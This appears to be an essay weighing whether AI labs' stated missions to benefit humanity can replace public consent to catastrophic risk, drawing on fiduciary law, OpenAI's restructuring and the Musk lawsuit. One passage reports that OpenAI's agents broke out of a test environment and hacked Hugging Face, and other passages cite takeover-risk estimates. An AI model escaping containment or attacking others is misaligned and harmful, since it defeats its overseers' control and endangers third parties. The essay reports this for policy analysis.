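# Can an AI lab's mission to benefit humanity stand in for the public's consent to the risk?

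## What is the argument from a mission to benefit humanity?

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say their purpose is to benefit humanity. Some of their leaders also say the technology could kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity, or all of it. This is usually called catastrophic risk, and the companies have not asked the billions of people who would bear it whether they accept it. One defence of going ahead anyway appeals to the companies' purpose. It holds that they may proceed because they are taking the risk for everyone's sake and people would agree to it if they understood it. This defence raises old questions in moral philosophy and law about when one person may act for another, and whether the fact that people would consent can stand in for their actual consent.

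In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but you think there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline.

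Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the GPT-5 model. The passenger knows the odds, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the danger of a new AI model. More is at stake on both sides in Altman's case, with eight billion lives instead of four and a very useful product instead of five minutes. The driver asks first, while Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives he may be risking. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

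His point about the stakes is the least secure of them, because much of the story's force comes from the gain being only five minutes. If the car were carrying a passenger with a burst appendix to hospital, a 1% risk might be worth taking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has similarly compared developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery. But even on the way to hospital, the driver should ask first if there is time. Whether a risk is worth taking for those who bear it is a separate question from who may decide to take it. The argument from mission is an attempt to settle the second question by answering the first.

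### What the companies say they are for

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In its 2018 Charter, it gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary holds power over the affairs of someone else, the beneficiary, and must use it loyally and carefully for them. The standard example is a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance. OpenAI also promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first.

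OpenAI's tax returns contain a second series of mission statements, because American nonprofits must describe their mission or main activities to the Internal Revenue Service each year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted and compared the versions for 2016 to 2024. In the 2016 version, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and aimed to develop digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit" humanity. In the 2021 version, it changed "most likely to benefit" to "benefits". A year later it added the word "safely". In the 2024 return, it cut the statement to a single sentence: its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

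The removal of "safely" got most of the attention. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) says that every previous return had contained the word, but in Willison's versions it appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The earlier ones refer to "safe" AI technology. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University who noticed the change, takes it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. The wording alone is weak evidence for that, because the remaining sentence is the mission sentence from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI also promised to try to build safe AGI.

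The other deletion matters more for the argument from mission. OpenAI no longer describes itself in its returns as unconstrained by a need to make money, a phrase it dropped around the time it became a more ordinary business. It agreed on the new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. By Ebrahim's account, that structure gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation still appoints the company's board, but that doesn't settle who could force the board to keep to the mission.

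On 26 April 2026 Altman published a new statement of what guides the company, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It keeps the mission sentence and adds five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the fiduciary sentence. It also omits the promise to step aside for a rival project, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. Under democratization, Altman writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, "and not just" from the labs.

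OpenAI has not clearly repealed the fiduciary duty. Altman's post does not say that the principles replace the Charter, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026. But in the policy agenda it issued at the start of that month, the company named the five principles as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). The Charter and the principles fit together awkwardly in any case. A fiduciary decides on behalf of beneficiaries, often because they cannot, while a company that wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions is proposing that the beneficiaries decide for themselves.

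The other two companies use similar language. Anthropic has stated its corporate purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and Google DeepMind has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Neither statement includes a fiduciary duty. In Häggström's summary of the companies' origins, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders shared a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI in turn. Each group thought it was important for humanity that it, rather than the others, build superintelligence first.

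### How large the leaders think the risk is

Häggström recalls that in interviews in 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk at between 10% and 25%. In May of that year, both men and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In an interview that aired in November 2025, Amodei told CBS News, "I think it is an experiment," and added that Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on it. OpenAI called the risks of superintelligence "potentially catastrophic" that same month, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

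Newer figures come from Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. That month, according to Inc. Russia, he estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he spoke of perhaps 20% within a year, according to *Член на борда на OpenAI* ("OpenAI board member"), an article on the Bulgarian site Dir.bg. The article also reports his estimate of about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if development continues by the fastest and easiest route.

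Christiano's numbers are not directly comparable. The September figures concern loss of control, while the 20% covers anything arising from misaligned AI that would stop a person living a normal life, from death or enslavement to collateral damage. He offers them as his own judgement, not OpenAI's, and there is no accepted model for calculating such odds. Amodei's range is three years old, and Häggström reports it without a time frame. So these figures are personal estimates, but they show how large a risk the argument has to justify. The people giving them have authority over the leading labs, and none of them puts the risk as low as one in a billion. The low end of Amodei's range is ten times the risk that Häggström's passenger turns down.

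### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. The lab acts for humanity: it builds advanced AI in order to benefit everyone.
2. If the lab succeeds, humanity will benefit enormously.
3. The benefit is so large, compared with the danger, that the gamble is in people's interest.
4. People who understood the gamble and thought clearly about it would therefore agree to it.
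5. A lab may do to people what they would agree to, and so it may impose the risk on them.

Someone can accept the early steps and reject a later one, because the steps are different kinds of claims. Step 1 is about the lab's purpose and its loyalty to that purpose. Step 2 is a forecast. Assessing step 3 requires a probability of disaster and some view of how people's lives would go without advanced AI. Step 4 infers what people would choose from what is good for them, but people often turn down things that are good for them. Step 5 is a moral principle, and it is the only step that gives the lab an authorization, meaning an act or fact that gives someone the right to do what would otherwise wrong another person.

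The mission in step 1 makes the argument more persuasive in two ways. First, it makes the benefits easier to believe in, since a lab that cares about everyone is more likely to share the gains and to stop when the danger grows. Observers can check whether the lab's conduct supports this. Second, the mission makes the lab seem entitled to decide for people, as a guardian decides for a child, though good conduct does not establish that authority. Step 1 can still seem unnecessary, because a gamble that is good for people is good for them whoever runs it, and a company that cared only about its share price could argue steps 2 to 5 just as well.

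No leader of these labs appears to have made the full argument, so the five steps are a reconstruction. The closest is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that a much more prosperous future was possible, that people would "have to manage risk to get there", and that the risk might be existential. In the closing passage, which the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported in *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*, they argued that continuing was worth the risk. They thought that halting development would also be dangerous and would require something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway.

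That takes the post roughly as far as step 3. Instead of taking step 4, the three men called for strong public oversight. They wrote that people around the world should together set the limits for AI systems, and admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. So they were asking for the public's real agreement, and did not claim that imagined agreement would be enough.

Later statements are similar. Fortune (2025) reported that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. On 30 November 2026, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. The post he and Brockman published that day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, included a commitment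 to never build superintelligence rather than build it in a way that surrenders human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The reconstruction is worth examining because development continues before the public has decided. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had no mechanism for letting the world's people set the limits. Three and a half years later Altman still described society's decision as something to come, and the company had gone on building. When it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, it did so on its own judgment. If a lab may run a catastrophic risk before the public has decided, something other than the public's consent must permit it. The benefit to humanity is the obvious candidate, and the companies put it at the top of their documents.

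A mission to benefit humanity is also a better stand-in for consent than the interests of investors. Suppose that a chemical firm stores an explosive next to a town because the site is cheap. The shareholders collect the savings while the townspeople bear the danger, and it would be absurd to tell the townspeople that they would agree if they thought about it. They can complain that the firm is using them for its shareholders' gain. A lab that really worked for humanity could answer that complaint, because the people bearing the risk, including its own staff, would be the same people who stood to gain. The case then looks more like a medical treatment with serious side effects, where the patient bears the harm and also gets the benefit.

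This answer is stronger the more closely the people who would benefit match the people who bear the risk. Humanity as a whole can gain while many people do not. An eighty-year-old and an eight-year-old face different prospects from the same gamble, and prospects also differ by place, because the benefits would reach some places late or never. OpenAI's shareholders also stand to gain in ways that other people do not, so the removal of the phrase about financial return matters to the argument. A lab can pursue a mission to benefit everyone and still reward some people far more than others for a risk that they all bear.

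### Five kinds of consent

Steps 4 and 5 rest on what people would agree to, and "consent" can mean several things that are easy to confuse. Actual consent is permission that someone really gives, in words or by conduct, as when your neighbour asks to borrow your ladder and you say yes. Tacit consent is actual consent given by conduct rather than words. For example, a man tacitly consents to a vaccine when he rolls up his sleeve for the nurse, knowing that this conveys his permission.

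Presumed consent is a prediction that a particular person, who has had no chance to give or refuse permission, would give it. For example, a neighbour with the spare key might enter a flat to close a tap because water is running out under the door and the tenant is abroad. She relies on what she knows of this tenant, and her prediction would fail if he had told her never to enter.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement that people would give under stated conditions, such as being fully informed and rational. A man refuses a flu vaccine because he believes it will give him flu, but he would accept it if he knew that it could not. He therefore consents hypothetically, even though anyone predicting his actual answer should presume that he would refuse. Because hypothetical consent depends on the stated conditions, whoever sets them has a good deal of influence over the result.

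The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "normative consent" to mean consent that a person would be wrong to refuse, and that therefore counts as given. Suppose someone has collapsed in the street, and the only passer-by with a phone refuses to lend it for the emergency call because she is saving the battery for a film. She would still refuse if she were perfectly informed. On Estlund's approach, her refusal lacks its usual force because it was wrong.

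A lab can claim little actual consent to catastrophic risk. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not tacitly agree to let the company risk her life, and billions of people have never used a chatbot. Asking everyone runs into a different obstacle, which Häggström takes from the literature on informed consent. A patient can refuse treatment for himself, but if each of eight billion people could veto an engineering project, nothing that affected many people would ever go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

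Häggström concludes that the medical model does not suit decisions on this scale. He argues that the companies instead need collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters understand it. In August 2025, he saw no such election. The argument from mission relies instead on hypothetical consent, which needs no election and gives no one a veto. This makes the claim hard to refute, because even if a survey showed that people would refuse the gamble, a defender could reply that they would accept it if they were better informed.

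## Does a duty to humanity give a lab authority over it?

The argument starts from the claim that the lab acts for humanity, which can mean acting in humanity's name or acting for its good. A lawyer acts in her client's name. He hired her, he can tell her to settle the case, and what she signs binds him. A woman who leaves groceries on a poor neighbour's doorstep acts only for his good, and her kindness doesn't entitle her to sell his car, even if the sale would benefit him. A lab with a mission to benefit humanity has promised to act for humanity's good, but it would need to act in humanity's name to claim a right to put humanity at risk.

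A lawyer's client is a principal, someone who can normally appoint, instruct and dismiss the person who acts on his behalf. A beneficiary may have none of these powers. For example, a ten-year-old whose grandmother left money in trust for her didn't choose the trustee, can't tell him what to invest in, and can't fire him. But she can sue him, through an adult who represents her, to make him repay any money he steals or carelessly loses.

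Humanity is not the principal of any AI lab. The public can't appoint, instruct or remove the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Staff and investors have come closer to having that power. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. Humanity is therefore at most a beneficiary, and it may not have even the protection the ten-year-old has.

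### Who can hold OpenAI to its mission

OpenAI began as a charity, and the beneficiaries of a charity are in a weaker position than the girl. A private trust needs beneficiaries whom a court can identify, because they enforce it, but a charitable trust needs a purpose that benefits the community, such as relieving poverty or supporting medical research, and its beneficiaries are an indefinite group. If a charity for the poor of Ohio squanders its money, no poor person has lost money that was hers, so usually none can sue. A public official sues instead. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) traces this role to the English Crown. In the United States, it belongs mainly to state attorneys general.

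The officials who matter most for OpenAI are the attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it is headquartered. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". But Jennings was elected by the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, so almost none of the people she legally represents could vote for or against her. She is responsible for keeping the nonprofit to its purpose, not for agreeing to a risk of death on behalf of eight billion people.

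Jennings and Bonta used their position when OpenAI reorganized. The company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Under the first plan, from December 2024, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business. The two attorneys general negotiated a different structure, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to it. The main terms appear in Jennings's announcement and in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

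- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of stockholders.
- A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
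- The Foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to its "public beneficiaries".
- OpenAI must meet Bonta's office regularly, and must give him 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

Altman left the fiduciary sentence out of his 2026 principles, but under these terms a version of it is still a legal duty of the Foundation's directors. The rule about safety is also good evidence for the claim that OpenAI acts for humanity's good. Whether to release a model that might kill people is a question of safety, so the directors must decide it without considering the stockholders' interests, a rule that doesn't apply to directors of an ordinary business corporation.

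Critics doubt that the structure will work as written. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, welcomed the power to halt releases but noted that an unpublished document defines part of it. Stockholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The new structure also drops OpenAI's earlier commitment to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is evidence that it could try, but the reversal of that decision supports Weissman's view.

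Outside safety and security, the ordinary Delaware statute applies. The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The statute does not rank these, and Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have yet to define what the balance requires. The public benefit provisions also give no individual a claim, because under the 2018 edition of the same section they create no duty for directors to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit.

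Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and only large ones. The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which would make 2% worth about $10 billion. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. A listing would lower the threshold to $2 million worth of shares, so more investors could sue. People who own no shares still could not, although a catastrophe could kill them too.

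Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether anyone except a public official could enforce OpenAI's original mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had broken a charitable trust by turning the organization into a closed, profit-seeking business. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing (no legal right to bring the claim) and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already indicated, according to Fortune (2025), that the balance would favor Musk if his donations had created a trust, and that he couldn't challenge the conversion if they hadn't.

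Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* let Musk's case go to trial. She explained that before 1964 only California's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in the state. That year the state's supreme court allowed other people with a "sufficient special interest" to sue too, partly because one office would struggle to police every charity. The court still worried about harassing lawsuits from the general public. Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor who gives money for a specific purpose has the necessary interest, so Musk could sue. Whether he had attached conditions to his gifts was disputed and left for the trial to decide.

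The trial did not settle Musk's allegations against OpenAI. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had missed the three-year deadline to sue (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only questions about the deadline, and Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*, 2026).

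OpenAI's victory therefore does not show that it kept to its mission. The ruling on standing matters more here. Musk is part of the humanity that OpenAI promised to benefit, but he had standing to sue because he had donated money. Even a donor has far less authority than a principal. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, told Fortune that without a binding contract, a donor can't control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

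Everyone else has to ask an official to act. In May 2026 a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups wrote to ask Bonta to revisit his deal with OpenAI, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Public Citizen and other nonprofits have since sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them pause development, the Russian trade site Sostav reported in November. They will have to persuade a judge that they have the right to sue.

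The officials have become more active since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. California sued on 16 November. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every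 major lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The suit names the nonprofit as well as the company, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Yet Bonta could bring claims of this kind against a business with no mission to benefit humanity. A quarry owner whose blasting throws rocks onto a public road creates a nuisance whether he does it for profit or to build a hospital. A court may weigh how useful the work is, but his good intentions don't give him a right to throw rocks onto the road.

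### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors have the same balancing duty. It has added a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The plan was for five trustees with no financial stake in the company to hold a special class of stock that would let them choose and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who would then elect their successors in consultation with the company. One of the original five, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

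In a purpose trust like this one, the trustees serve a stated purpose, here Anthropic's own, and no beneficiary has a claim on them. According to Anthropic, the company can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement.

The trustees thus have some of a principal's powers over Anthropic's directors, and having no stake in the company should help them judge its risks fairly. But the public does not choose the trustees, cannot dismiss them and cannot sue to enforce the trust. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary business corporation, and has no comparable arrangement.

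Better enforcement would make step 1 of the argument more credible. If any citizen could sue OpenAI for betraying its mission, we would have more reason to believe that the company acts for our good, but it would still be unclear why the company has the right to decide for us.

### Has anyone entrusted the labs with this power?

A fiduciary duty limits how someone uses a power she already has. The grandmother's will gives the trustee control of the girl's money, and his duty of loyalty restricts what he may do with it but gives him no further powers. Even if he concludes, out of loyalty to the girl, that she would be happier at another school, he can't enrol her there, because the grandmother entrusted him only with the money. The legal theorist Paul Miller has argued that a fiduciary exercises powers that properly belong to someone else. If that is right, we can always ask where someone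 who claims to be a fiduciary got the power.

OpenAI's donors gave it money, and its investors gave it much more, but they could give only what was theirs, which did not include authority over other people's lives. Delaware gave the company a legal form that lets it own property and make contracts in its own name but gives it no power over strangers.

In the agreement with the attorneys general, who represent the beneficiaries, Bonta agreed not to oppose a change in corporate structure. But the memorandum contains nothing about permission to run a catastrophic risk, and in its final clause he reserves all his rights.

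Governments license nuclear power stations and let airliners fly over houses without getting every resident's agreement. If a legislature licensed a lab to run a stated level of catastrophic risk, the lab would have something much closer to an authorization, at least within that country. But the authorization would come from the legislature, and a lab with no mission to benefit humanity could hold the same licence. The absence of a ban is weaker than a licence, because it means only that the lab breaks no law by going ahead, and plenty of lawful conduct still wrongs people.

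A duty to benefit people does not by itself give authority over them. Suppose a medical charity exists to benefit everyone with a rare muscle disease. Its trustees may decide which research to fund, because donors entrusted them with the money. But they may not give an experimental drug to a patient without his consent, even though their purpose is to help patients like him and they may be right that the drug is his best chance.

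This assumes that a fiduciary must receive its power from someone else. The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent argue that the power need not come from the beneficiaries. In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), they treat states as fiduciaries of the people under their power, and for some purposes of humanity as a whole. Most people never agreed to be governed by their state, just as children never chose their parents. On this view, states and parents still owe duties because they hold discretionary power over people who are vulnerable to it. International law entrusts states with public power on condition that they use it for the people they govern. A government that enslaves or tortures those people acts outside its authority.

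Part of this carries over well to AI labs. A company whose models could kill everyone has great power over everyone, and it can't escape responsibility by saying that nobody appointed it. It might owe people even-handed concern and an honest account of what it is doing, even if it had no mission statement. Latsonas doubts that a fiduciary duty to something as broad as "humanity" could constrain anyone. Criddle and Fox-Decent's account offers a partial answer, since states have duties to millions of strangers and some of those duties, such as the ban on torture, are quite definite.

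Their explanation of why a state may govern without each person's consent does not extend to a private company. They follow Kant in treating people as free and equal, so no private person may impose terms on another simply because he thinks the terms are fair. If two farmers disagree about a boundary, neither may settle it for both. They need a public authority that acts in the name of both, and the state's claim to rule rests on doing that job. A private company is like one of the farmers. Even if it is wiser and kinder than the other, it is still imposing its own judgment on an equal, which is the problem public authority exists to solve.

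A defender of the labs could answer that no public authority governs AI for the whole world, that somebody has to act in the meantime, and that founders of states often had no mandate either. We sometimes accept this kind of reasoning, as when a doctor on a plane takes charge of a passenger who has collapsed. But the doctor did not cause the emergency, and she hands over as soon as an ambulance crew arrives. The labs are building the technology that gives them their power. Even without a world government, legislatures, regulators and courts could decide part of the question now.

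Trust law already deals with fiduciaries whom nobody appointed. Suppose an old woman's trustee dies, and a neighbour starts collecting her rents and paying her bills without anyone's authority. Lawyers call him a *trustee de son tort*, roughly a trustee through his own wrong. A court will hold him to a trustee's duties, so he must account for the money and repay any losses, even though he never had the job. He can't use those duties to show that he was entitled to take over, because he owes them only as a result of taking over. A lab that declares itself a fiduciary for humanity can bind itself in the same way without gaining any right to the position.

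### Equity, revenue and rivals

Even if someone had entrusted a lab with the decision whether to run the risk, its leaders would face the strictest rule in fiduciary law. A fiduciary may not act where her own interests conflict with her duty, or keep a profit she makes from her position, unless the beneficiaries give fully informed consent.

Courts apply this rule even to people who have done no obvious harm. In *Keech v Sandford*, an English case from 1726, a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hold it for the child, even though the child could not have got it. Latsonas cites the most famous American example, *Meinhard v. Salmon*. Salmon ran a property with a partner and accepted a valuable new lease from the landlord without telling his partner. Judge Benjamin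 Cardozo held Salmon to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive".

The rule is so strict because outsiders can rarely see why a fiduciary made a choice. If a trustee sells himself the family house at what he calls a fair price, the beneficiaries may be unable to prove that he should have waited for a better one. The problem is worse with catastrophic risk. If some of a lab's researchers think that delaying a model for a year would cut the risk of disaster from 5% to 4%, nobody has an accepted method for checking either number. The delay would also lose the company revenue, and perhaps its lead. Even if its leaders don't lie, this could affect their decision by making the more convenient estimate seem slightly more convincing.

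In private notes from 2017, which Gonzalez Rogers quoted in her order in the Musk litigation, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Later that year he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The notes concern the organization's structure, not the safety of any model, and in them he also called taking the nonprofit from Musk morally wrong. They don't establish that money decided anything, but they make it hard to maintain that a public mission keeps a lab's leaders from thinking about personal gain.

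More recent conflicts involve the board. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card*, which is openly hostile to OpenAI, says that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. It also says that Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. According to the site, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras two months after the October 2025 agreement, and Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held equity in Cerebras. These deals are ordinary business conflicts, and a director can favour his own supplier without endangering anyone. But the same people would have to decide whether to stop a profitable model, and stopping it could lower the value of their holdings.

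The Foundation also has a conflict of interest. Besides its 26% stake, it receives more shares if the company's share price grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation spends its money on charity, which is a fair answer to a charge of greed because the public benefits from its gains. The incentive to move quickly remains, though, since a director could sincerely believe that the extra billions for medical research justify an early release.

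Rivalry can bias judgment even when no money is involved. OpenAI tried to guard against this by promising in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it. The California memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it doesn't legally bind the company. OpenAI's own people would also have to judge whether a rival deserved their help, and they would lose the race by deciding that it did.

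A lab's leaders would die in a catastrophe too, so they have a strong reason to avoid one, unlike a trustee who gambles only with other people's money. But sharing the risk doesn't align their interests with everyone's. A founder who stands to gain billions and a place in history might accept a 5% risk of death that a schoolteacher would refuse.

The law allows a fiduciary to act despite a conflict of interest if the beneficiaries validly consent. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law on which Gonzalez Rogers relied, gives the conditions. The beneficiary must have the capacity to consent, or a representative who can bind her. She must know her rights and the material facts that the trustee knows or should know. The trustee must not have obtained her consent by improper conduct. She then can't hold the trustee liable, but her consent doesn't bind the other beneficiaries,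 so if two of three sisters let the trustee buy the family house, the third can still object.

A lab could not meet these conditions for humanity. More than two billion people are children, and although courts can sometimes consent for children and the unborn, no court has done so for all the world's children. Full disclosure would have to include the company's internal evidence of danger and its leaders' financial stakes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety are deceptive and that its lack of transparency hides the true extent of the risk, while OpenAI points to the detailed technical and independent reports published since the Hugging Face attack. Even with perfect disclosure, each person would still have to agree, and among eight billion people somebody will refuse.

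English judges have also considered fiduciaries who claim that the other side would have agreed. In *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), two sisters bought a hotel with a man they trusted, who hid the truth about his contribution to the price. If he had been honest, they would still have gone ahead but asked for a larger share of the profit. The Court of Appeal made him give up his entire profit because the sisters had not agreed to the deal he was really making. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court declined to relax this strict approach in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners*. These cases are about who keeps a profit, so they can't settle who may endanger a life. Still, if "they would have agreed" doesn't excuse a hidden business interest, it would be strange for it to excuse risking everyone's lives.

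A trustee who can't get valid consent can hand the decision to someone without a stake, or ask a court to make it. OpenAI has taken a step in that direction by giving the power to halt releases to a committee whose chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, he and Christiano are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who don't sit on that board.

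## Would the gamble be in people's own interest?

If people without a stake in the company made the decision, they would still have to work out whether people are better off with the gamble or without it, which is the question in step 3 of the argument from mission. Economists and philosophers usually judge such a risk *ex ante*, or by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. For a man who would otherwise have died within months, an operation may have been in his interest ex ante even if he died during it.

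*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the fullest case that advanced AI is a gamble of this kind. Nick Bostrom is one of the best-known writers on the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and he still believes in that danger. He argues that even a large risk can be worth taking for the people alive today, because most of them will otherwise die within a few decades.

### The patient with heart disease

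Critics often accuse AI companies of playing Russian roulette with the human race. Bostrom thinks this comparison leaves out that people who refuse to play also die eventually, and about 170,000 people die every day.

Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, she can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of a fatal heart attack each day. A bypass operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds, she gets many more years in better health. The heart disease stands for ageing and ordinary illness, and the operation stands for superintelligence. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that shared our goals could cure diseases and reverse ageing, for example by regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost. It might also help prevent wars and engineered pandemics. He therefore sees both options as dangerous,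 whereas the roulette comparison assumes that one is safe.

Bostrom's surgery comparison is a better answer to Häggström's taxi story than quibbling over the odds. Häggström's passenger loses five minutes by refusing to jump the bridge, while Bostrom's patient loses most of the life she could have had by refusing surgery. But the comparison is too favorable to AI. A heart surgeon knows from thousands of earlier operations how many patients die and how long the others live, and nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Most people also need treatment much less urgently than the patient does, since a healthy ten-year-old can expect to live about as many decades as the patient can expect months.

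Bostrom limits his claims in several ways. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which he calls a person-affecting perspective. He leaves for later the impersonal perspective, which also counts people whose birth depends on what we do. He sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. Most importantly, he writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Nobody controls the timing of AI, and an attempt to pause it could backfire by moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

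### Where the 97% comes from

In his simplest model, Bostrom compares never building superintelligence with launching it now and accepting some risk that everyone dies immediately. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half the world's people are younger than their early thirties. If they survive the launch, he assumes they have an average of 1,400 years left. That number comes from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that level for good, the average remaining life would be 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

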